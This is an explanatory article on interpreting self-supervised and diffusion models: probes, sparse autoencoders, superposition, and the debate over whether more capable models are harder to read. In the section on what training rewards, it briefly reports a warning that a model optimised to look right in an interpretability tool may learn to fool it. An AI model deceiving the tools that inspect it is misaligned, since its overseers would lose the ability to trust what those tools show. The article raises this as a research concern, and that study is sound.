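# Interpretability of self-supervised and diffusion models, and whether capability costs transparency

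## How these models are trained and how researchers read them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. It is needed because nobody specifies what each of a network's internal weights should mean. Engineers choose an architecture, training data and a training objective (or loss), a number that measures error. An algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of weights until that number is small. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

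Self-supervised models learn by predicting one part or view of their data from another. They include large language models and many of the image encoders that turn pictures into numbers for other software to use. Diffusion models, an overlapping family, learn by removing noise and include image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Training does not attach familiar names to the internal variables of either kind of model, whereas a network that learns from human labels has at least a few such names, at its output.

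### Representations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The new list is called a representation of the input, or of part of the input, and its entries are called activations. In *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023) write this as $y = f_\theta(x)$, where an encoder $f$ with weights $\theta$ maps an image $x$ to a representation $y$.

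Many current models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each piece of the input. In text the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), and in images they are square patches. One of the smaller vision transformers in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one extra token that gathers information from the whole picture. At each of its 12 layers, the model keeps a vector of 384 numbers for each of these 197 tokens, which makes 75,648 unlabeled numbers per layer for a single picture.

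### Learning from labels

In supervised learning, people first attach a label to every example. A classifier for 1,000 categories ends in 1,000 scores $v_1, \ldots, v_{1000}$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum, and the loss for a picture with label $c$ is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(v_c)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j)}.$$

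The loss is small when score $c$ is much higher than the others. The underlying representations must therefore keep whatever separates the categories and may drop everything else. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) note in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that classifiers tend to lose information about colour, or the ability to count, because the categories do not depend on them. Caron and colleagues similarly complain that a label often reduces a rich picture to one concept from a preset list of a few thousand.

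### Learning without labels

Uelwer and colleagues reduce self-supervised learning to two steps. A method first creates a target for each item using only the item itself, then applies ordinary supervised learning to predict that target. Methods differ in the target they create.

**Context prediction** hides a part of the data, or a later part, and trains the network to predict it from what surrounds or precedes it. For text the missing part may be a masked word, as in the language model BERT, or the next token, as in the GPT models. In the next-token case the loss is the cross-entropy from above, with the vocabulary in place of the categories:

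$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A next-token model is both self-supervised, because its training targets come from the text itself, and generative, because it can produce new text. It computes probabilities for the next token, a program samples one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Wittscher (2026), in *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision*, observes that generative approaches dominate self-supervised work on language, while computer vision uses both generative and contrastive approaches.

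For images, a masked autoencoder removes patches and learns to fill them in. Its loss is the squared difference between predicted and true pixels. The share of missing patches has to be high, around 75%, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that the network could fill small holes by copying. In an older task, the network sees two patches from one image and learns to predict where one lay relative to the other. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces this task to Doersch and colleagues in 2015. All these tasks push the network to represent how the parts of a scene or a sentence go together, at least where simpler cues are not enough.

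**Contrastive learning** trains a model to give similar representations to two views of the same item and dissimilar ones to views of different items, rather than to predict pixels or words. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, which makes the two views by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring the same image. An encoder computes a representation $h$ for each view, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps $h$ to a vector $z$. The loss is calculated from $z$ alone. After training, the researchers discard the projection head and use $h$ as the image's representation.

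The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced. In the version that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, $U$ is the network's output for one view, $V_0$ its output for the matching view (the positive), and $V_1, \ldots, V_K$ its outputs for views of other items (the negatives):

$$p_0 = \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \cdots + e^{s_K/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}[\log p_0].$$

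Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between $U$ and $V_i$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and $p_0$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true match. The formula is again a classification loss, but the network has to pick the partner from $K+1$ candidates instead of picking a category. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and two negatives have similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 to $U$. A positive with similarity 0.4 gets a probability of about 0.71 and a loss of 0.35. If training raises its similarity to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.003.

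van den Oord and colleagues also worked out what the best possible score would measure, which is how much likelier a candidate is given its partner than it is in general. So the representation should keep what the two views share. The choice of views therefore matters a great deal: if one view is a recoloured copy of the other, exact colour is no help in matching them, and the network has little reason to keep it.

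**Self-distillation** does without negatives. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that has the same architecture. Each turns a view of the image into a probability distribution over $K$ output positions, $P_s$ for the student and $P_t$ for the teacher, and the student's weights change so as to reduce the cross-entropy

$$H(P_t, P_s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{(k)} \log P_s^{(k)}.$$

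The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student receives both large and small ones, so the student has to predict from a small part of the image what the teacher computed from most of it. The teacher needs no separate training because its weights are a running average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ between 0.996 and 1.

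The two networks can match perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure researchers call collapse. DINO avoids this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one position from dominating, and by using a low temperature, which stops the distribution from becoming uniform.

### Diffusion

A diffusion model also takes its targets from the data, with the help of a random number generator. Training starts from a clean image $x_0$, a noise level $t$ between 1 and $T$, and an array $\epsilon$ of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each value in the image. In the common formulation a program mixes them:

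$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

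A guess about the noise is also a guess about the picture, since solving the mixing formula for the clean image gives $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t))/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. (For a finite training set the loss has an exact minimiser, which would only give back training images.)

To generate a new image, a program runs the network in a loop:

1. Draw $x_T$ as pure noise.
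2. Run the network on $x_t$ to get the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$.
3. Remove a little of it and add a little fresh noise: $x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t \eta$, where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, $\eta$ is new random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size.
4. Repeat from step 2 until $t = 1$, and leave out the fresh noise in the last round.

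A diffusion model generates an image over many denoising steps, each of which is one pass through the network. Faster samplers take fewer, larger steps but use the same loop. Because one image takes many passes, researchers have to identify a representation by its step as well as its layer and position in the image. The same weights do rather different work at different steps, since only the coarse layout can be recovered at high noise and only fine detail is missing at low noise.

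### Which variables get a name

All of these objectives compare the network's output with a target. For someone interpreting the network, they differ in what a single number in that output represents.

| Objective | Target | What one output number stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Label prediction | Category that a person assigned | A category with a human name |
| Masked word, next token | Missing piece of text | A token in the vocabulary |
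| Masked patches | Missing pixels | A value at one pixel |
| Relative position | Where a patch lay | A place, such as "upper left" |
| Contrastive learning | The matching view | Nothing set in advance |
| Self-distillation | The teacher's output | Nothing set in advance |
| Diffusion | The added noise | Noise at one place |

In a supervised classifier, each output score corresponds to a word because a person decided, for example, that position 282 means "tiger cat". If someone swapped that score with the one for "fire engine", the loss would increase sharply. Each score is usually a weighted sum of the representation in the layer before it, so each category also corresponds to a direction in that representation, which can be given the category's name. The labels don't name anything in earlier layers this way, so most of the classifier's internal representations are unlabelled.

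In contrastive learning, the loss does not give any single output coordinate a meaning. InfoNCE depends only on the angles between output vectors, so rotating all of them together leaves the loss unchanged. DINO's loss also stays the same if the $K$ output positions, which resemble category scores, are shuffled in the same way in both networks. Caron and colleagues point out that the extra token that summarises the picture is "not attached to any label nor supervision". Identifiability is the problem of whether the data and the objective together still determine the learned variables, and up to which transformations.

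Language models are a partial exception, since their output positions stand for words. But those words are only candidates for what comes next in the text, and the model may have predicted them using properties of the passage that no output position names, such as its topic, its tone, or whether the speaker is lying. Captions similarly give image generators human words as input without assigning any internal variable to a particular word.

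### Features and superposition

Researchers look for features, the properties that a model represents, without being given names for them. A single neuron, one entry of the representation, often doesn't isolate a feature, because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues describe the working assumption that researchers adopted instead, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A representation $h$ is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i a_i \phi_i$, and researchers read the strength of feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$.

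Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\phi_1 = (1,\,0), \quad \phi_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \phi_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the representation is $(1, 0)$. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The two false readings are interference. Setting negative readings to zero removes them and leaves the correct reading of 1 for feature 1.

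This method works only when few features are active at once. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the representation is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both active features appear at half strength. With all three active, the vectors cancel, and the representation is the same as when none are active. The example also shows why it is misleading to read single neurons. The first coordinate changes with all three features, and the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, so the interference between any two can be much smaller.

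It is still uncertain how well this picture fits large models. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons can also have several meanings when there are no more features than neurons. Some features seem to lie along curves or in small subspaces instead of single directions.

### Probes

A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher trains to read a known property from a representation. To look for dogs, the researcher collects photographs with and without dogs, runs them through the model without changing its weights, records $h$ at one layer and fits

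$$\hat y = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. The human labels that were missing from training come back here, from outside. Researchers who build self-supervised models use the same device as a yardstick. Chen and colleagues, for instance, train a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and take its accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation.

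A probe can detect only the properties researchers train it to predict. If it is flexible enough, it may compute a property from related information instead of reading it directly from the model. One check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Low accuracy is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

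### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. In the version with a hard limit, training solves

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2\right], \quad z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \quad \lVert z\rVert_0 \le k.$$

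The columns of $D$ are the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $z$. For a 384-dimensional layer, a dictionary eight times as large has 3,072 entries, and with $k = 32$ every representation becomes a list of at most 32 dictionary entries with their strengths. In the two-dimensional example, a dictionary with the three directions as its columns and $k = 1$ would turn $(1,0)$ into "feature 1, strength 1" and discard the interference.

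Earlier versions used a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, proportional to the sum of the entries' absolute values, instead of the hard limit. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are clearly present, which is one reason researchers developed the newer variants. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparsity to approximate what a layer computes, so that researchers can link features before the layer to features after it.

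The dictionary entries also come without names. A person or, now often, a language model proposes a description of each entry based on the inputs that activate it most. The entries can be unreliable. In Barez and colleagues' example, an entry for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed it. A larger dictionary can split one entry into several. When researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of the entries stay the same, though the frequent and clear ones tend to return. An SAE therefore offers one useful decomposition of a representation, but it takes further argument to show that the model itself uses that decomposition.

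### Interventions, and the difference between decodable and used

Probes and SAEs show what researchers can decode from a representation, but not whether the model uses it. For example, a representation might have two entries, one for an object's shape and one for the lighting, and the next layer might give the lighting entry a weight of zero. A probe would read the lighting perfectly, even though that entry would have no effect on anything the model does. Real networks can carry unused information like this from earlier processing.

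To test for use, researchers change the representation during a run and watch the output. They can remove a direction $w$ by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

In activation patching, researchers record part of a model's representation of one input and insert it while the model processes another. In steering, they change a feature during a run, most simply by adding a direction $v$ to the representation $h$, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe's weights, an SAE's dictionary, or the difference between the average representations of two groups of inputs.

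If the output changes as expected, that is evidence that the feature matters causally. It doesn't show that the model stores the information only along that direction, and a large $\alpha$ can push the representation to values that no natural input produces. A removal that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret, because the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Researchers who steer a model also need an output that people can judge. Steering a language model shifts the probabilities of the next words, and steering a diffusion model changes the picture. An encoder such as SimCLR or DINO returns only a vector, so researchers have to add a way to see the effect, such as a classifier trained on top or a search for the images with the nearest representations.

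## The argument that stronger models are harder to read

People who say that AI becomes more opaque as it improves may be making any of three claims. The first is that flexible model classes, such as neural networks, are harder to read than simple ones, such as short decision trees. The second is that large neural networks are harder to read than small ones. The third is that the training objective affects readability, so a network trained with a contrastive loss might be harder to read than one of the same size and architecture trained on labels. These claims need separate evidence, because neural networks can be harder to read than decision trees even if large networks are no harder to read than small ones.

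### Flexible models and simple ones

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave the comparison of model classes its classic form. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. A random forest grows 50 or 100 such trees, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. Breiman once showed a tree about delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges, and as he left he heard one tell another that he had always known a certain district was dragging its feet. Nobody could read the combined vote of 100 trees that easily. He graded trees A+ on interpretability and B on prediction, and forests F and A+. The test errors behind the prediction grades, in percent, include these:

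| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, drew this argument as a chart in its 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI, placing learning methods along a smooth curve on which explainability falls as performance rises. The curve was not based on data, and its axes had no units. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, present their own version as tentative and qualify it in the text. They expect a trade-off when the function to be learned is complex, the data are spread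 widely over the possible values of each variable, and there are enough data to make use of a complex model. Data from an industrial process kept within narrow limits may not meet these conditions, in which case the complex model's extra flexibility is useless or harmful. Large collections of images and text seem to meet all three.

### When a readable model is among the accurate ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a more accurate model need not be harder to interpret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, with three rules that an algorithm found. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS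 uses over 130 factors, but the rules have a similar error rate on data from Broward County, Florida.

COMPAS is an odd comparison, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her credit-scoring example is more relevant. In 2018 FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted default just as well, and one of them won a prize. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpretable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

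Rudin's explanation for such cases builds on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and many of the resulting equations may come within 1% of the lowest error. The Rashomon set is all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model.

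Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states the condition exactly. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models under consideration, $L(h)$ the error of model $h$, and $h^*$ the model with the lowest error. The accurate models are those within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best,

$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

If $\mathcal{H}_C$ is the set of readable models, a trade-off exists only when $\mathcal{H}_A \cap \mathcal{H}_C = \emptyset$, meaning that no accurate model is readable. This depends on $\epsilon$ and on what counts as readable, so two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a trade-off exists.

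According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), one cause of overlap between the two sets is noise in the labels. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, so analysts restrict themselves to a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the models perform about as well as the best one. A practical test, from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is to run several different algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

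Vision and language fail that test badly. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields and attributes this to the absence of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two people with the same criminal record may behave differently. Breiman's table loosely fits this explanation. The forest gains most on letters and digits, where the image nearly determines the answer, and least on diabetes. The glass data fit less well, since the forest improves a lot there but still misclassifies more than a fifth of cases.

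Rudin's distinction does not fit these models neatly. She defines a problem as noisy if the target is random given the input. Next-token prediction is noisy in this sense because the same opening words can continue in many ways, and so is predicting the noise in a heavily corrupted image. Large networks still outperform simpler models at these tasks. The better explanation is probably another condition in her argument, which requires that a simpler class of functions can approximate the complex class well. No known scorecard or rule list predicts text nearly as well as a transformer.

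Rudin thinks even vision models can be made partly readable without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. But its readable layer sits at the end of that ordinary network, whose earlier layers still compute the representations being compared.

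*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that approximating an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off, even where fitting the original noisy labels would not. A researcher fitting noisy labels can pick any model in the Rashomon set, but one using a sparse autoencoder or probe to explain an existing model, such as Stable Diffusion, has to match that model's particular function, and each simplification risks leaving out something the model does.

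### From opaque to more opaque with size

The comparison between neural networks and simple models is mostly settled, and the remaining dispute is whether larger networks are harder to read than smaller ones. The answer depends partly on what "readable" means. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) liken interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description. On that measure, larger models will usually be less readable almost by definition. People who look for features instead ask whether each part of a model makes sense on its own, and every part of a very long description could be clear.

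In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he thinks modern generative models are opaque because nobody designs their mechanisms. A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there, whereas a generative model's mechanisms emerge during training. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares creating them to growing a plant, where the gardener supplies water and a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. He doesn't think the opacity is permanent, and would bet on a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, though he fears that very powerful models will arrive sooner.

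This explains why a network of any size starts out opaque. Small networks are trained in the same way as large ones, so the claim that stronger models are harder to read needs more premises, four of which are common.

One argument is that large models have more features than people can list. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may have a billion or more. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 30 million would need about 250 working years. But people no longer have to do this by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models to describe millions of dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders. Olah thought in 2019 that a full translation of a network into code might be as long as the Linux kernel and still be understandable,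 and programmers work on the kernel without keeping all of it in mind. This counterargument holds only if the descriptions are accurate.

Another premise is that stronger models do more computation between the states that people can read. When one of Anthropic's models was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas before it produced "Austin", and the word "Texas" never had to appear in the output. More layers leave room for longer chains of this kind. Anthropic's researchers had traced only a small number of them by hand when Amodei wrote, and he expected there to be millions. But a stronger model doesn't necessarily do more hidden computation, because it may write its intermediate steps as text. Researchers now estimate the longest stretch of computation without a readable state, called the opaque serial depth, separately from capability. Extra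 layers don't necessarily make individual features less clear either. InceptionV1, an image classifier with 22 layers, seemed clearer to Olah than AlexNet, an older one with eight.

Some features also have no human word. Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any person, must have abstractions that human players lack. He had seen a mild form of this in ordinary image classifiers, from which he learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He was able to learn these features, which counts against the argument, and he expected stranger ones to take more effort but remain within reach at first. The evidence from Go is mixed. In a later review, posted as a comment on a post about Olah's views, Daniel Filan observed that strong programs had changed how people play in the corners of the board. But players had learned this from the programs' moves and win estimates, and Filan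 knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had got from the internals.

The last premise is that training rewards only a lower loss. Amodei writes that how AI models learn and operate is not optimised at all for human legibility. That is true of nearly all models, so it cannot explain why stronger ones would be harder to read. If training ignores readability at every size, readability could rise, fall or stay flat as models grow. A clear concept may even lower the loss, if it predicts the data better than a mix of cues. Developers can also change what training rewards, and some have recently trained language models to be readable and studied how they scale. Olah and his co-authors warned that a model optimised to look right in an interpretability tool may learn to fool it.

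### A curve with a valley

Olah expected interpretability to fall, rise and fall again as models get stronger, rather than decline steadily. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) includes a graph from Olah's talks that plots interpretability against model strength. The curve starts high, because simple models such as linear regression have coefficients that anyone can inspect. It then falls into what people later called the valley of confused abstractions, where models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes that only roughly match them. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises until somewhere around human performance. It then falls again, because the concepts remain crisp but become alien to people.

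Hubinger doubted the final fall in interpretability. He thought it might reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a person with AI assistance might see interpretability level off or keep rising. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* carries a disclaimer that everything in it is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments.

The evidence for the rising part was thin. Filan accepted that stronger image classifiers appeared to use concepts closer to human ones, but nobody had shown how the networks built them. Images that researchers optimise to excite a single neuron can also be unrecognisable, which suggests that the neuron's apparent meaning is incomplete. Even an understandable concept can be hard to find, since people understand their own concepts but neuroscientists cannot identify most of them from the brain's wiring.

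Olah later added caveats in a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. He had made the graph for a talk in about 2017, as a "vague intuition", and asked people not to take it too seriously. He based it on what he called qualitative and unsystematic observations of image models. He found a classifier of handwritten digits easy to understand if it had no hidden layer, and very hard if it had one. Larger convolutional networks for digits and small photographs were perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet was noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 seemed easier still.

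Olah also listed other explanations for the pattern. Small models may overfit, memorising quirks of their training data, and features for those quirks are hard to interpret. Larger models may store fewer features in superposition, which would make their neurons look cleaner even if the concepts were no better. These two effects may reinforce each other, because a feature that responds only to a few memorised cases is rarely active and therefore easy to pack in with others. Alternatively, the pattern may be specific to vision. Olah suspected a mixture. If the improvement came from the data and not from capacity, adding capacity alone would not produce more of it.

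The post that drew this comment was about language models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had told its author that he doubted the valley existed there, since transformers with one layer are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". The author replied that the smallest transformers might come before the valley, with current large models still inside it. This reply reconciles the curve with Nanda's observation, but makes it nearly untestable as long as nobody can say in advance where on the axis a model belongs. Olah thought that superposition was the main driver in language models, whose features tend to be active more rarely than those of vision models. Another commenter guessed that discrete inputs such as tokens suit clean algorithms, while an image network must use much of its capacity to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

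Researchers have since compared the interpretability of vision models by testing human participants rather than relying on impressions. They did not find that scale alone makes the networks easier to interpret.

### Scoring explanations of neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the effect of size on interpretability in language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The score measures how well the predicted activations match the real ones. If the explanation is "words about weather" but the neuron also fires on stock prices, GPT-4 misses those activations and the score drops.

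OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented explanations of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model, but most of the explanations scored poorly. It also reported that the technique did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

This result only indirectly supports the claim that larger models are harder to read, because the score depends on the explainer as well as the neuron. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or only that GPT-4 missed it. Size is also not the only property of the explained model that matters, since training with different activation functions (the nonlinear step in each layer) improved the scores.

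Later work cast doubt on the method but did little to settle whether the trend was real. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 neurons activated on all and only the text that GPT-4's explanations described, and whether intervening on a neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons they described had little or no effect. Researchers meanwhile moved from neurons to the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which more often seem to have a single meaning, and trained such autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude. If superposition makes neurons confusing, the 2023 scores may mostly have measured how features were packed into neurons, and a large model's features could be quite readable even if its neurons are not.

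The newer methods have also had trouble with large models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's history of the field, says that by 2024–2025 techniques that had worked on artificially simple research models were failing on real language models, and that teams mapping the same model reported different results. These problems are a reason to doubt the maps, and they make it more plausible that larger models are harder to read in practice. But size may not be the cause, because real language models also differ from the simple ones in their data and training.

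### The training objective as a separate cause

The whole dispute over the curve has the same problem. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from human labels, whereas the transformers Nanda had in mind learned to predict text. The two groups differ in kind of data, architecture and objective, so we cannot tell from comparing them which difference made the small image models hard to read and the small transformers easy.

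The arguments about model classes don't help either, since Breiman and Rudin compare models that fit the same labels. Amodei's point about growth applies to a supervised classifier as much as to a diffusion model, since labels name only the classifier's outputs. Training with labels could plausibly make a network easier or harder to read. Labels supply named directions and let the network discard information, which may make it easier to read. But a network that only has to separate fixed categories can use any cue that separates them, including cues that match no object or property a person would pick out. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need networks of similar size and architecture that differ in their objective, or data whose true causes they know in advance.

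## What training without labels recovers from synthetic images with known causes

When researchers render images from causes they have chosen, they can check a learned representation against those causes. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the 3DIdent data set for this purpose. Each of its 250,000 images shows a coloured object above a coloured floor, under a spotlight. Ten numbers determine each image: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one each for the hues of the object, floor and spotlight, and one for the spotlight's position.

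Write $c$ for the vector of causes, $g$ for the renderer and $f$ for the encoder. The picture is $x = g(c)$, and the encoder's output depends on the causes through the combined map $m(c) = f(g(c))$. The causes are identifiable up to a class of transformations if every encoder with the lowest possible loss has an $m$ in that class. The smaller the class, the more a person can read from the result:

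| Identifiable up to | What each coordinate can mean | What it takes to read a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering, sign and scale | One cause | Finding the right coordinate |
| Rotation | A mixture of causes | A linear probe |
| Any invertible linear map | A mixture, possibly skewed and stretched | A linear probe |
| Any invertible map | A curved mixture | A nonlinear probe, in general |

### Why pictures alone do not fix the coordinates

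Suppose a picture has two causes, the object's horizontal position $c_1$ and the brightness $c_2$, and both are independent standard Gaussian variables. Their joint density is

$$p(c_1, c_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(c_1^2 + c_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the new variables

$$c_1' = 0.71\,c_1 - 0.71\,c_2, \qquad c_2' = 0.71\,c_1 + 0.71\,c_2,$$

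and sends the point $(1, 0)$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$. The new variables are again independent standard Gaussians. A renderer that first undoes the rotation and then applies $g$ would draw the same pictures equally often, so no collection of pictures, however large, can favour one description over the other. Yet moving the object to the right now changes both variables, and neither of them is position or brightness.

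The same problem arises with other distributions if the renderer can be any nonlinear function. For example, if both causes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point $(0.84, 0.50)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, rotates to $(0.71, 0.71)$, and converts back to $(0.76, 0.76)$. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each mixes both causes.

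The general result is a theorem that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Take any two or more independent causes that have a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible maps $T$ that leave their distribution unchanged and satisfy

$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial c_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

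almost everywhere, so that every new variable depends on every old one. A method that receives only single pictures cannot tell the two sets of variables apart. Its representation may separate one set into individual coordinates (researchers call this disentanglement), but then it mixes up the other.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so a method could still succeed in practice if its built-in biases happen to suit the way real pictures arise. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few noisy numbers (here ten) and reconstructs the picture from them. Each variant adds a penalty meant to separate the causes. They trained every variant at six penalty strengths, on seven data sets and from 50 random starts, for a total of 12,600 models.

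They then scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A model with a poor setting and a lucky start often outscored one with a good setting and an unlucky start.

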